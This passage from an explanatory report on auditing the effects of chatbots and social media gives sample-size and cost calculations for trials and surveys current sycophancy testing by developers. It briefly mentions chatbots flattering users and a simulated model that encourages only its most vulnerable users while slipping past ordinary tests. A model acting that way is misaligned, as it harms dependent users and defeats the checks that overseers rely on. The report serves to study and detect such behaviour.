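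The same method would suit chatbots. An auditor could ask for advice from many accounts that differ only in how lonely or dependent the user seems. This might catch a model that encourages only the most vulnerable 2% of users. Ordinary tests missed such behavior in simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. Such an audit measures only what a system tells people, so measuring how it affects them would still require a study of people.

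### How many people a test needs

A trial with two equal groups needs roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which limits false alarms when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

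In earlier experiments, switching on X's algorithm moved political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, and six weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved people's emotional state by about 0.05 standard deviations. The table shows the number of people needed in each group to detect effects of these sizes.

| Design | 0.12 s.d. | 0.05 s.d. |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, one survey at the end | 1,090 | 6,280 |
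| Individuals, with a survey beforehand as well | 390 | 2,260 |
| Whole schools of 200 pupils, one survey at the end | 5,430 | 31,270 |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.8 between people's answers before and after, which removes much of the noise. The third assumes that 2% of the variation between pupils comes from differences between schools. Because answers from pupils at the same school then partly overlap, the required number of pupils rises by a factor of 1 + (199 × 0.02), or about five. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take 157 schools in each group.

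People also drop out. Of the 1,662 people who qualified for the ten-day experiment by Piccardi's team, 1,256 completed it. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 8,300 people per group to finish with 6,280, and a year-long study would probably lose more.

The 2020 deactivation study paid each participant in its main group $150. Paying 12,560 participants at that rate would cost about $1.9 million, a large sum for a university department. By comparison, 12,560 people were one in every 40,000 of OpenAI's weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025.

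A test on this scale can be worthwhile even if most alarms about technology are false. Suppose that only one new feature in twenty is harmful, and that a harmful one does ten cents of damage to each of 500 million users. The expected damage is $2.5 million per feature, which is more than the test costs. If a company tested 100 such features, it would detect about four of the five harmful ones and wrongly flag two or three of the 95 harmless ones, so it should repeat any test that finds harm before it withdraws the feature.

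### What developers and institutes test now

Developers mostly test what their models say. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to check for sycophancy before each launch, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has released a tool called Petri that holds simulated conversations with a model and scores the replies for problems such as flattery and encouraging delusions. Tests like these are quick enough to run on every new version, but they depend on someone having anticipated the problem, and tests with simulated users can't show whether a model makes people lonelier.

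Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have worked on some of the slower studies with human participants, including the four-week trial of warm chatbots and the comparison of AI with expert persuaders. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, urge researchers to correct the recurring faults of social media research before many new studies on AI and young people repeat them. One fault is that studies are too short, and even four weeks is short for a product that people may use for years. OpenAI already assigns users at random to new versions of ChatGPT before a launch. It could learn about slower effects by extending some of those comparisons to a year and asking users about their lives as well as collecting their ratings.
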